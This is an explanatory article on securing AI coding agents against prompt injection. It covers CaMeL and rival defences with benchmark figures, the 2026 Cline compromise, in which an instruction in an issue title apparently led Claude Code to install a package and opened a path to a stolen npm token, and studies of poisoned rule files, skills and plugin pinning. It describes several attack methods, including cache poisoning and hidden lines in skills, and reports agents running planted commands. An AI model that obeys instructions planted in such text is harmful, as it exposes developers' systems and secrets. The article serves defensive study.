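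The program in step 1 works like the query with the question mark. Its structure is complete before anyone opens the notes, so text in the notes can supply a value but can't add a step. The tags in steps 3 and 4 record where each value came from, which the harness of an ordinary agent doesn't do. CaMeL stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", and capabilities are the same idea that Hardy favoured for his compiler.

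This guarantee is real but limited. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can change what the email says. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL treats the user's initial prompt as trusted, which is a problem if the user has pasted in text from elsewhere, and that information can leak through side channels. Someone also has to write and update the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that users who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything.

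Willison called CaMeL the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't just add more AI. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier said it seemed an important advance.

### What the guarantee costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles office work, Slack messages, travel and banking, and some of the text its tools return contains hostile instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support this claim only for the attacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.0%, compared with 41.5% for an agent with no defence. But CaMeL failed to complete most of the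 ordinary tasks.

| Test on AgentDojo tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Completed with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| *Twin Agent* | 30.9% | 61.9%, with no defence |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97, with SecureClaw's own defence |

Both papers propose a rival to CaMeL, so their authors had less reason to get the best out of it. To save computing costs, Hu, Jacob and colleagues let CaMeL try only three times to write its program, instead of ten, which they say lowered its result from the roughly 35% its designers had reported. But another paper, *Kairos* (2026), also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks when there was no attack.

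Some of the failures occur because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that an ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the output, while CaMeL needs a description in advance. CaMeL's designers consider writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

The policies cause a more serious loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks switched on, about half as many as the paper's own design. The paper cites the developers of a similar system, who found that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". If a user asks her assistant to pay whatever account number appears in an emailed invoice, a policy that protects her from forged invoices will also stop the payment. She can approve the payment herself,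 or a programmer can *endorse* that piece of data in advance, declaring that the system may trust it. Endorsement let the paper's design complete more tasks but made it somewhat less secure.

CaMeL also can't handle a task that depends on instructions in the text. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which applies a similar design to web browsing, gives the example of a user who tells her agent to find an email from her boss and do whatever it says. The agent can't write a program with the right steps before it opens the email. If it writes new steps after reading the email, it is following instructions from the email, which the design is supposed to prevent.

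### Agents that must act on what they read

Much of a coding agent's work depends on what it reads along the way. When a developer asks for a fix to a failing test, the agent doesn't know which files to open until it has read the error message, and its first change often produces a different error. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for secure agents but apply only one, the Dual LLM, to software engineering. In the safest version they consider, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. Hostile instructions are unlikely to survive this conversion, but the coding model also loses every explanation and example.

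They also consider asking the developer to approve sensitive actions. This burdens the developer, and they warn that a hijacked agent can bypass the approval step. It can add an import of a malicious package to the code without installing it, and the developer may then install the package herself when the program fails to build.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues measured the problem on 232 real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues. To each bug report they added a short instruction telling the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to write a code to a new file or delete an existing one.

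| Design | Bugs fixed | Planted instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The same model, also without a defence, followed only 10% of the planted instructions in a test with finance and customer-management tasks. The attacks differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a bug report may be an especially good place to hide an instruction, because it is meant to request changes to the project and one more request doesn't look out of place.

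Strict separation fixed no bugs because the model that could edit the code received no information from the bug report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets some information through. A quarantined agent reads the report and passes on only numbers and choices from fixed lists, such as the type of bug, the number of the file and the first and last line to examine. Another agent uses these to write three possible plans without reading the report, and a quarantined judge returns the number of the best one. The editing agent then works from that plan. Like the shop's visitor choosing a column to sort by, the author of the bug report can only choose from existing options. A false report can still send the agent to the wrong lines, but Jacob and colleagues exclude this from the problem they address.

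In Twin Agent, an exploring agent reads the bug report, follows the editing agent's progress and sends it hints in ordinary words. Each hint is limited to 100 characters, just enough to explain, for example, that dates without a month cause a crash. A detector checks each hint for instructions. Hu, Jacob and colleagues assume that an attacker can't write an instruction that fits within this limit and gets past both the detector and a recent model. The design therefore again depends partly on the model's judgement, and they say it offers no formal guarantee.

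The team also attacked Twin Agent themselves, using their knowledge of how it works. They gained full control of the exploring agent, but the editing agent carried out the harmful instruction in only 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When they repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the editing agent never carried out the instruction again, which suggests that chance played a large part. One success in twenty may still be enough for an attacker who can file many bug reports. The team left out attacks spread over several exchanges because they would have cost too much, so the test was not very demanding by the standard of Nasr and colleagues. Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

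Both bug-fixing designs treat only the bug report as untrusted. The editing agent still reads the project's files directly, and in Twin Agent it also reads the output of every command. In many projects, strangers wrote much of that text too, including the documentation and error messages of dependencies. Hu, Jacob and colleagues treated all tool output as untrusted when they tested Twin Agent on AgentDojo. It completed about as many tasks overall as the undefended agent, but only 66.7% of the Slack tasks, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. Neither team tested a coding agent with all tool output treated as untrusted.

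*Kairos* lets the agent plan as it goes and enforces security where the agent's actions reach the rest of the system. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. When there was no attack, the defended agent completed 51.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% for the undefended agent. During attacks, however, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. An attacker who can't take over the agent may therefore still be able to stop it from doing its job.

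David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's permissions. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers should have only the tools its owner would give those strangers.

The rule is workable for bug reports on public projects. Anyone can read the code, change their own copy and propose the change, so an agent that has read a stranger's report can do the same in a sandbox that contains no passwords or publishing tokens. A maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent can still be confused, as David C says, but it has nothing to steal and can't publish anything. Companies that give up this separation for convenience take a real risk, as an attack on the coding agent Cline showed in February 2026.

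The rule is much harder to follow on a developer's own computer, where the agent may read a stranger's documentation and then need the developer's rights to install a package or test against a private database. She can split the work into sessions with different rights, but the second session can't safely read the first one's notes, because hostile text may have influenced them. Even in the sandbox, the agent produces code that someone will run. A hijacked agent could hide a flaw in an otherwise useful patch, so the maintainer has to read it as carefully as a patch from the stranger.

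## The Cline release of February 2026: from an issue title to a published package

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers had recently celebrated five million installations. On 17 February 2026, someone outside the project published a new version of its command-line program on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, another AI agent they had not asked for. The intruder used a stolen publishing token, probably obtained by writing instructions in the title of a bug report that a language model then followed.

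### From the issue tracker to the release credentials

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Claude Code whenever someone opened an *issue*, a public bug report or request, on the project's GitHub page. Claude was supposed to examine the issue and write a first response. *Post-mortem*, Cline's official account (Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could trigger the workflow and that Claude could run shell commands while it worked.

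The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, where a model can't reliably distinguish it from the maintainers' instructions. Khan, a security researcher, noticed the problem within days and tested it on a copy of the repository (*Clinejection*, 2026). In the title of his test issue, he told Claude to install a package before continuing with the issue. Claude installed it in every attempt, and the package's install script ran Khan's code before Claude could examine it.

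This gave an intruder control of the temporary machine that handled the triage. The workflow could read the source code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code, and as Willison (2026) notes, it didn't have the credentials for publishing releases. An intruder could reach those credentials through the *build cache*, where workflows store downloaded dependencies so that the next build doesn't have to fetch them again. GitHub lets every workflow on a project's main branch read and add to the same cache, even if the workflow doesn't need it.

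Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, but when the cache exceeds its size limit, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An intruder could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, then store malicious files under the same names. The workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions would later load those files and run them with access to the publishing credentials. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared oversized caches only once a day, which made this attack much harder.

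Cline's production releases needed a maintainer's approval and didn't use the cache. These precautions failed because the credentials for test versions could also publish production versions. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied each token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm Cline published test and production versions under the same package.

After Claude followed the instruction in the issue title, the rest of the attack was conventional and did not depend on a language model. It relied on excess permissions, a shared cache, credentials with too much access, and install scripts.

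### Khan's reports and the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The maintainers deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked npm's list of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but didn't include the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials for npm and for Open VSX, one of the extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing credential.

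At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish cline@2.3.0. According to Rizwan, the program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The only changes were a new version number and an added install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent.

Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that a monitoring system run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30. By then npm had served the bad version about 4,000 times. Deprecating a version adds a warning but doesn't remove the file, and Plate (2026) found in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that 2.3.0 was still available afterwards.

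### What is known about the intruder's route

Cline has established which token the intruder used and why it still worked. The account of how the intruder got the token is a strong inference. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title and says that a "third party" used the token, but does not say that this person stole it through an issue title.

Khan was also cautious at first. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly builds had failed in a way typical of Cacheract, a tool for poisoning build caches that Khan had published. He concluded that someone had apparently tampered with the cache. He called the triage workflow the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. He was more definite after the unauthorised release, writing in an update that someone else had found his test repository and used its contents to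 attack Cline and get the credentials. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* reproduces the update.

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, found evidence for this in a public archive of GitHub activity. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a since-deleted issue opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January. The issue's title followed the pattern of Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible since 2 January. The name of the account that opened it imitated GitHub's own automation. Within five minutes, the account's owner had closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The first suspicious build failure came three days later.

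The archive preserves the issue's text but not a record of what Claude did after reading it. Bargury could not recover the script that the title would have led Claude to run. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft. The Hacker News (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it describes Khan's chain as "exactly what happened".

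There is weaker evidence that the same person opened the issue in January and published the release in February. Bargury attributes both to one account with high confidence. But a draft of his forensic report, in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), still left open whether that account had published the release or a third person had obtained the token.

Bargury also believes that the intruder was a bug hunter making a demonstration. The release did no deliberate damage. A day before the Cline issue, the same account had been used to attack a test project of the software company New Relic that, he says, invited people to look for flaws. That attack used an older method, hiding shell commands in the name of a branch (a parallel line of development in a code repository).

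### Titles in shell scripts

Build systems were vulnerable to text in titles and branch names before anyone connected them to a language model. GitHub's *Script injections* warns workflow authors about the problem and lists titles among the text an attacker may control.

Suppose a maintainer wants a workflow to print the title of each new issue. She might write this:

```
run: echo "${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
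```

GitHub replaces the placeholder with the title before the shell starts. The shell then reads the title as part of the script, so a title with suitable punctuation can end the maintainer's command and begin another. It is the same mistake as pasting a visitor's email address into a database query. GitHub (2023) recommends passing the title through an environment variable instead:

```
env:
  TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
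run: echo "$TITLE"
```

The shell now looks up the title only after it has read the script, so the title can't add a command, just as a visitor's text can't change a parameterised query.

In August 2025, attackers used this flaw to reach the npm packages of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. On 21 August, Nx had added a workflow that checked whether pull request titles followed the project's format. Socket's *Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* quotes the maintainers' explanation that they only meant to print the title. They had also used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which gave the workflow rights over the repository. According to Nx, the attacker put shell commands in a pull request's title, used the workflow's rights to run the publishing workflow with a malicious script, stole the npm token and published infected packages.

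In both the Nx and Cline attacks, a stranger with a GitHub account wrote a title, ran code in the project's build system, moved from a minor workflow to the one that published releases, and took an npm token. Cline's mistake was to let a model with a shell process untrusted text, which Rizwan calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The quoted description would fit Nx's mistake equally well.

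Nx's maintainers could fix their flaw with the environment variable, but it took more than one attempt. GitHub Security Lab found that they had corrected the workflow on the main branch but not on older branches, where an attacker could still trigger the vulnerable copy by opening a pull request against one of them. Once every copy was corrected or deleted, an attacker could no longer exploit the flaw through a title.

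The same fix would not have helped Cline. Its maintainers could have put the title in a variable, but Claude would still have had to read it to triage the issue. A scanner that looks for titles inside shell scripts would have found nothing, because the title went into a prompt. Filtering out punctuation would not have worked either, since an instruction in plain English needs hardly any. So strangers gained a kind of access through the model that build systems had allowed before, but the established fix doesn't correct the flaw that allowed it this time.

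Some developers think this puts the blame in the wrong place. In the discussion under LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a commenter called excors argued that a model only turns text into text. He wrote that the danger comes from the surrounding software, which carries out sensitive actions based on that text and would be just as dangerous around `echo`, a command that repeats its input. He is right about where the harm arises, because Claude's misreading of the title would have had no consequences if Claude had not had a shell.

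But excors also pointed out that programmers can normally restrict both what a component outputs and what the software does with that output, and that the first defence seems impossible with language models. Another commenter, kleptog, replied that some models can already be limited to output in a fixed format. This could work well for sorting issues, because if the software accepts only labels from a list, a hostile title can at worst get an issue the wrong label. But Cline wanted its bot to do more than label issues. It was supposed to investigate each one and write an answer.

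Attackers can use both kinds of flaw together. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes an automated campaign that searched public repositories for carelessly written workflows and hid its input in branch names, filenames and, in one technique, a prompt file for an AI tool.

### What Cline's remedies closed

Rizwan's post-mortem lists what Cline changed after the attack. The table compares those changes with the steps in the attack, including steps that are likely but unconfirmed.

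| Link | Kind | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude follows an instruction in a title | Model-mediated | Cline removed the triage workflow |
| Any GitHub user can start an agent that has a shell | Conventional | Cline will limit future automation to reading, without a shell |
| The release workflow loads files from a shared cache | Conventional | Cline stopped using the cache wherever publishing credentials are present |
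| Credentials for test versions can publish production versions | Conventional | Cline is reviewing its automation credentials |
| A stored npm token works until someone revokes it | Conventional | Cline revoked it and now uses only short-lived credentials on npm |
| npm runs install scripts automatically | Conventional | npm changed its default in July 2026 |

Npm's new defaults would probably have stopped Khan's test, because its package came directly from a Git repository. They would not have secured the workflow, because an attacker could have used a different issue title to tell Claude to do something else with its shell.

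The short-lived credentials come from *trusted publishing*. A maintainer tells npm which workflow in which repository may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed credential that identifies it, and npm checks the credential before accepting the release. The project no longer stores a publishing token that someone could steal and use later. Npm can also attach an *attestation*, a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced the release.

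Plate, of Endor Labs, found from npm's records that Cline had apparently set up trusted publishing before the attack but had not disabled its older tokens. The intruder used one of those tokens to publish version 2.3.0, so it had no attestation, which was one of the signs StepSecurity noticed. Plate suggests that users be wary when a package suddenly loses its attestations. He admits that they can hardly check hundreds of transitive dependencies by hand, and wants npm and other package managers to refuse such versions automatically.

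Trusted publishing alone would not stop an intruder who can run code inside the release workflow. The intruder could publish while the workflow is running, and the release could carry a genuine attestation. Keeping the shared cache out of that workflow is therefore as important as replacing the token.

Cline's plan for read-only automation also has a gap, because a tool that only reads files can still leak secrets. Microsoft (2026) later found that Claude Code's GitHub workflow ran shell commands in a sandbox without access to secrets, but that its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could reach an API key. A hostile issue could have led Claude to read the key and reveal it, for instance in a public comment. Microsoft told Anthropic on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files in a release on 5 May. Like the Copilot patch of 2025, that release closed one route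 but didn't stop the model from following instructions in an issue.

Microsoft therefore recommends the *Rule of Two*, under which an AI workflow should do at most two of three things: process untrusted text, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. A bot that answers strangers' issues needs to do the first and the third, so it must not have access to secrets. Cline's maintainers might have thought they were close to following the rule, since the only secret in the triage workflow was the key for Claude. To apply it properly, they would have had to know that the cache connected this workflow to the one with the publishing tokens.

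The usual inventories cover only the published package, the last step of the attack. The incident's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), identifies the unauthorised release as cline@2.3.0, so a company can search its SBOMs for that version. The vulnerable triage workflow was part of Cline's development process, not the package, so a user's SBOM would not have listed it.

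### A prank or a new pattern

Rizwan calls the impact on users low, and Plate thinks the attack has "more the character of a prank than a serious attack", mainly because OpenClaw is not malicious. Plate adds that the install script didn't start OpenClaw's background service, and he did not think users needed to replace their passwords and keys.

Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install. It can use the terminal and read the whole disk, its background service survives a restart, and older versions had a serious flaw that let an attacker take control of it. These are good reasons to be careful, but they apply less to this attack because the script fetched the newest version, which no longer had the flaw, and the service wasn't running. The LWN reader nickodell added that OpenClaw does nothing useful until its owner connects it to a language model, and that an attacker who wanted remote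 access could have installed a program made for that purpose. Nobody knows why the intruder chose OpenClaw, though other readers guessed that he found it funny.

The number of people affected is also uncertain. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, the blog post that prompted LWN's discussion, counts each download as a machine, but automated systems download packages too. Microsoft's threat researchers, quoted in The Hacker News, saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

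However, the harm was low only because of what the intruder chose to install. longform.social quotes Sarah Gooding of the security company Socket, who points out that he could have installed anything. Npm users download Cline about 90,000 times a week. In *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury writes that Cline's low severity rating made him suspicious enough to investigate. His draft report rates the vulnerability as high and the actual impact as low, which seems fairest.

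Practitioners who see something new in the attack disagree about what it is. The blog post behind LWN's discussion accepts that every technique was known but argues that the outcome was new, because one AI tool installed another. This is a weak reason, since an install script can fetch any program and it makes little difference to the attack that this one was an agent. Chris Hughes, a colleague of Bargury's at Zenity, points to the start of the chain. He told The Hacker News that when a single issue title can affect a published release, companies should treat AI agents as "privileged actors that require governance". Zenity sells security for such agents, but Khan's tests did show that an issue title could affect a release.

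Khan, Rizwan and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) all say that the individual techniques were familiar and that their combination was notable. Khan adds that agents with broad tools give attackers an easy way into build systems that previously required contributing code, compromising a maintainer or traditional build poisoning. The Nx attack suggests that an older route could be nearly as easy, since a title was enough there too.

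This new entry point may be harder for maintainers to notice. Microsoft began its research after seeing attempted injections in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker hid instructions in a part of the issue that a web browser doesn't display. A maintainer who opened the page would have seen an ordinary issue, but the model also received the hidden text.

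## Skills and rule files: shared components written in prose

The issue title that Claude followed at Cline was unsolicited, but developers also add other people's instructions to their agents on purpose, as skills and rule files, much as they add libraries to their programs. These components may consist mostly of English sentences, which a scanner can't parse the way it parses code. A model may also act on them differently from one session to the next.

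### How developers find, install and update them

A *rule file* contains instructions for an agent, such as which naming conventions or libraries to use in a project. Developers often copy one from a public collection. One such collection, used in the experiments in *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. The copy usually has no version number and stays the same until someone edits it.

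A skill has more structure. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a description and instructions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SKILLSHIELD* that an agent first loads only the name and description, and reads the rest when a request seems to call for it. A model decides when a skill applies, partly from its author's description, whereas a library runs where the programmer's code calls it.

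*Plugins* bundle skills with other additions to an agent. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that on 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published a common format that packages skills and MCP server settings in one folder. Developers install plugins from marketplaces. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* notes that some marketplace skills teach an agent to manage a project's dependencies, so a developer who installs one plugin may also let the plugin's author influence which packages she gets.

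Like package registries, these marketplaces let almost anyone publish, and what they publish operates with the user's permissions. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace, SkillsMP, lists more than 631,000 skills and requires no security review. PyPI and npm don't review a newcomer's first upload either.

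Npm keeps its own copy of each release, and the author can't replace it with different files under the same version number. A plugin marketplace may instead just point to a Git repository that the plugin's author controls. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* argues that Git is no substitute for a registry because authors can move its branches and tags to different code. JFrog sells such a registry, but Red Hat (2026) also notes that a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the main branch then, with no pinned version or hash to check. Some other marketplaces do pin each plugin to a reviewed version.

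### What poisoned rule files did to Cursor and Copilot

Liu and colleagues measured how often a poisoned rule file leads to a harmful command. Their test program, AIShellJack, loaded the file into Cursor 1.2.2 or GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, prompted the editor to reorganise the project's code according to the rules, and recorded every terminal command the editor ran.

The team used five rule files, each with a matching open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. They planted 314 instructions, one at a time, for actions such as searching for passwords, creating user accounts and copying data. The actions came from a public collection that companies use to test their defences. The team described each action in neutral technical language and presented it as a required part of the work.

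In Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model itself, 66.9% to 84.1% of the planted instructions succeeded, depending on the project. The team compared editors and models on the TypeScript project:

| Editor | Model | Planted instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Chosen by Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% (76.8% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
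| Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed far fewer of the instructions in Copilot than in Cursor, so the program around the model matters a great deal.

The team turned on automatic approval of commands and ran each test only once. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a matching command, even if the command didn't fully work. When two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand, they agreed with almost all of the program's classifications and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully worked. The editors and models date from mid-2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools.

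Two smaller tests with 20 instructions each show that the success of an attack written in prose can depend on its wording, whereas a command in an install script does the same thing however its author describes it. When the team stopped presenting the planted action as compulsory, successes fell from 15 to 0 or 1. The developer's own request made little difference. Between 15 and 19 of the attacks succeeded whatever she asked for, even when she didn't mention the rules.

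The same text can also produce different actions. One instruction was to overwrite the file that controls who may log in to the computer remotely. Cursor's Auto mode overwrote it directly, three other combinations of editor and model made a temporary copy first, and Copilot with Gemini did not follow the instruction and installed ordinary packages.

### Malicious code in a skill's examples

Explicit malicious commands no longer work on every agent. When Qu and colleagues put such commands into 1,070 skills in 2026, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out none of them. The team then hid malicious code in the examples and configuration templates that skills often contain. An agent treats such an example as the recommended way to do the job, copies it into its own work and may then run it, so the attacker doesn't need to include a suspicious instruction.

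The researchers wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand them to 1,070. They gave each skill to eight combinations of agent and model, along with a request to process a file using the skill's stated function. Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the agent had refused, written the malicious code or run it. Two security experts checked a tenth of the verdicts and largely agreed. The team repeated each apparent success at least three times and kept it only if most of the repeats also succeeded.

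| Agent | Model | Wrote or ran the malicious code | Ran it | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
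| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

OpenHands is an open-source agent that relied on the model's own training to resist attacks, while Claude Code adds checks of its own. Qu and colleagues' table shows that Sonnet ran more than four times as many of the malicious skills in OpenHands as in Claude Code. This doesn't support their conclusion that losing such checks barely affects a well-trained model. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the checks may not explain the whole increase.

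Only one skill got all three models in Claude Code to run its payload, a nine-line script that added the attacker's package index to the settings of Python's installer. Many companies run their own package index, and the models treated the change as routine setup. The agent's session could look harmless afterwards, but later installations might fetch packages from the attacker.

The experiment assumes that a developer has already installed the skill and that the agent has loaded it, so the percentages don't measure the risk of browsing a marketplace. They also depend on the attack, so a claim that a tool "resists" poisoned skills means little without the wording the testers used. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports that another team, Yang and colleagues, achieved success rates of about 96% on Gemini CLI and 72–74% on Qwen Code with 2,826 malicious skill files.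 Qu and colleagues got their malicious code to run on Gemini CLI only 4.2% of the time.

### How many public skills are harmful

The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13.4% of them had critical security issues, such as credential theft, backdoors or the copying of private data. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

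Liu and colleagues don't explain how Snyk decided which issues were critical, or how many of the skills it confirmed as malicious, so the 13.4% shouldn't be read as the share that attackers wrote. In the title of its own post, Snyk says that 36% of skills contained prompt injection. That is nearly three times as many, which suggests that the count depends heavily on what the scanner treats as a problem. For example, an instruction to run a command before doing anything else may be an attack or a necessary setup step.

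The 91% figure is more informative because, if most malicious skills also contain ordinary malware, a scanner has some code to look for, though the surrounding English may be what gets the agent to run it.

### The case for treating prose as a dependency

In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, security practitioners Jim Gumbley, of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, and Lilly Ryan start from the old problem that developers have wide access and bring many outside components into their work. They argue that agents add "new dimensions" to this because a poisoned rule file, MCP server or dependency can feed instructions into a loop that also runs commands. They also expect malicious activity to be harder to notice in a long exchange between a model and its tools.

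Even so, Gumbley and Ryan describe many of the emerging remedies as "very traditional best practices". They advise developers to limit the agent's rights, record what it does, and vet rule files and MCP servers as carefully as libraries. They also warn that people who see a lot of generated work start approving it without understanding it. They offer no measurements, but AIShellJack later confirmed their concern about rule files.

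Vetting a short text file should be easier than vetting a library. The malicious skills that Sonnet ran in Claude Code averaged 1,850 bytes, less than a printed page, while hardly anyone reads all the code of a large package. But the developer has to read the raw file, because a skill can contain hidden lines. Liu and colleagues cite research highlighted by OWASP in which three such lines made an agent send out a developer's SSH keys. She also needs to know what belongs in the file, since an unfamiliar package index looks suspicious only to someone who knows which index her company uses.

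### Plugin4Shell and pinning

A developer who has vetted a plugin wants to keep that version. Git identifies each *commit*, a saved state of a project, by a 40-character hash, and some marketplaces pin each plugin to the commit they have reviewed. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check these pins properly (*Plugin4Shell*, by Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman).

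Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains the flaw in the first three:

1. The marketplace tells the agent to install the commit with a particular hash.
2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch whose name is identical to that hash, puts different code on it and makes it the default branch.
3. The agent asks Git for the hash. When a branch and a commit share a name, Git chooses the branch.
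4. The agent installs the branch's code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI failed slightly differently, fetching the right commit but then confusing it with a branch. The fix for all four agents is to compare the hash of the code they received with the pin after Git has fetched it, and to stop if the two differ. Constantin says this takes one line.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the attacker's replacement could reach existing users when the marketplace next changed the pinned hash, without anyone having to install something new. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR found the flaw in May, built working attacks against all four agents and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it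 in Codex 0.146.0. By 18 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

GitHub replied that it already forbids branch names that look like commit hashes, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket, which allows these names. A marketplace could accept only plugins from GitHub, but this would exclude legitimate authors and not fix Gemini CLI.

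Plugin4Shell does not involve a language model. Any program that downloads code through Git could contain the same mistake, and updated agents no longer have it. AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, nevertheless calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem.

With the check in place, pinning works on prose as it does on code: the developer keeps the text she reviewed. But the text doesn't determine what the agent will do. GLM-4.7 ran the malicious code from 26 of Qu and colleagues' skills in Claude Code and from 290 of the same set in OpenHands. A company that changes its model or agent therefore has to test its pinned skills again. An outside change can also make a skill dangerous while its text stays the same. This would have happened to the skills that told agents to run `react-codeshift` if an attacker had registered the package before Eriksen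 did.

### Signatures and scanners

Liu and colleagues point out that publishing a skill takes little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no signature or security review. A signature would let the user check who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since. This could help when someone takes over a repository without getting the author's signing key. AIR reports such takeovers for 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. But a signature would have been valid on the malicious skill that AIR itself had published, which reached more than 26,000 agents.

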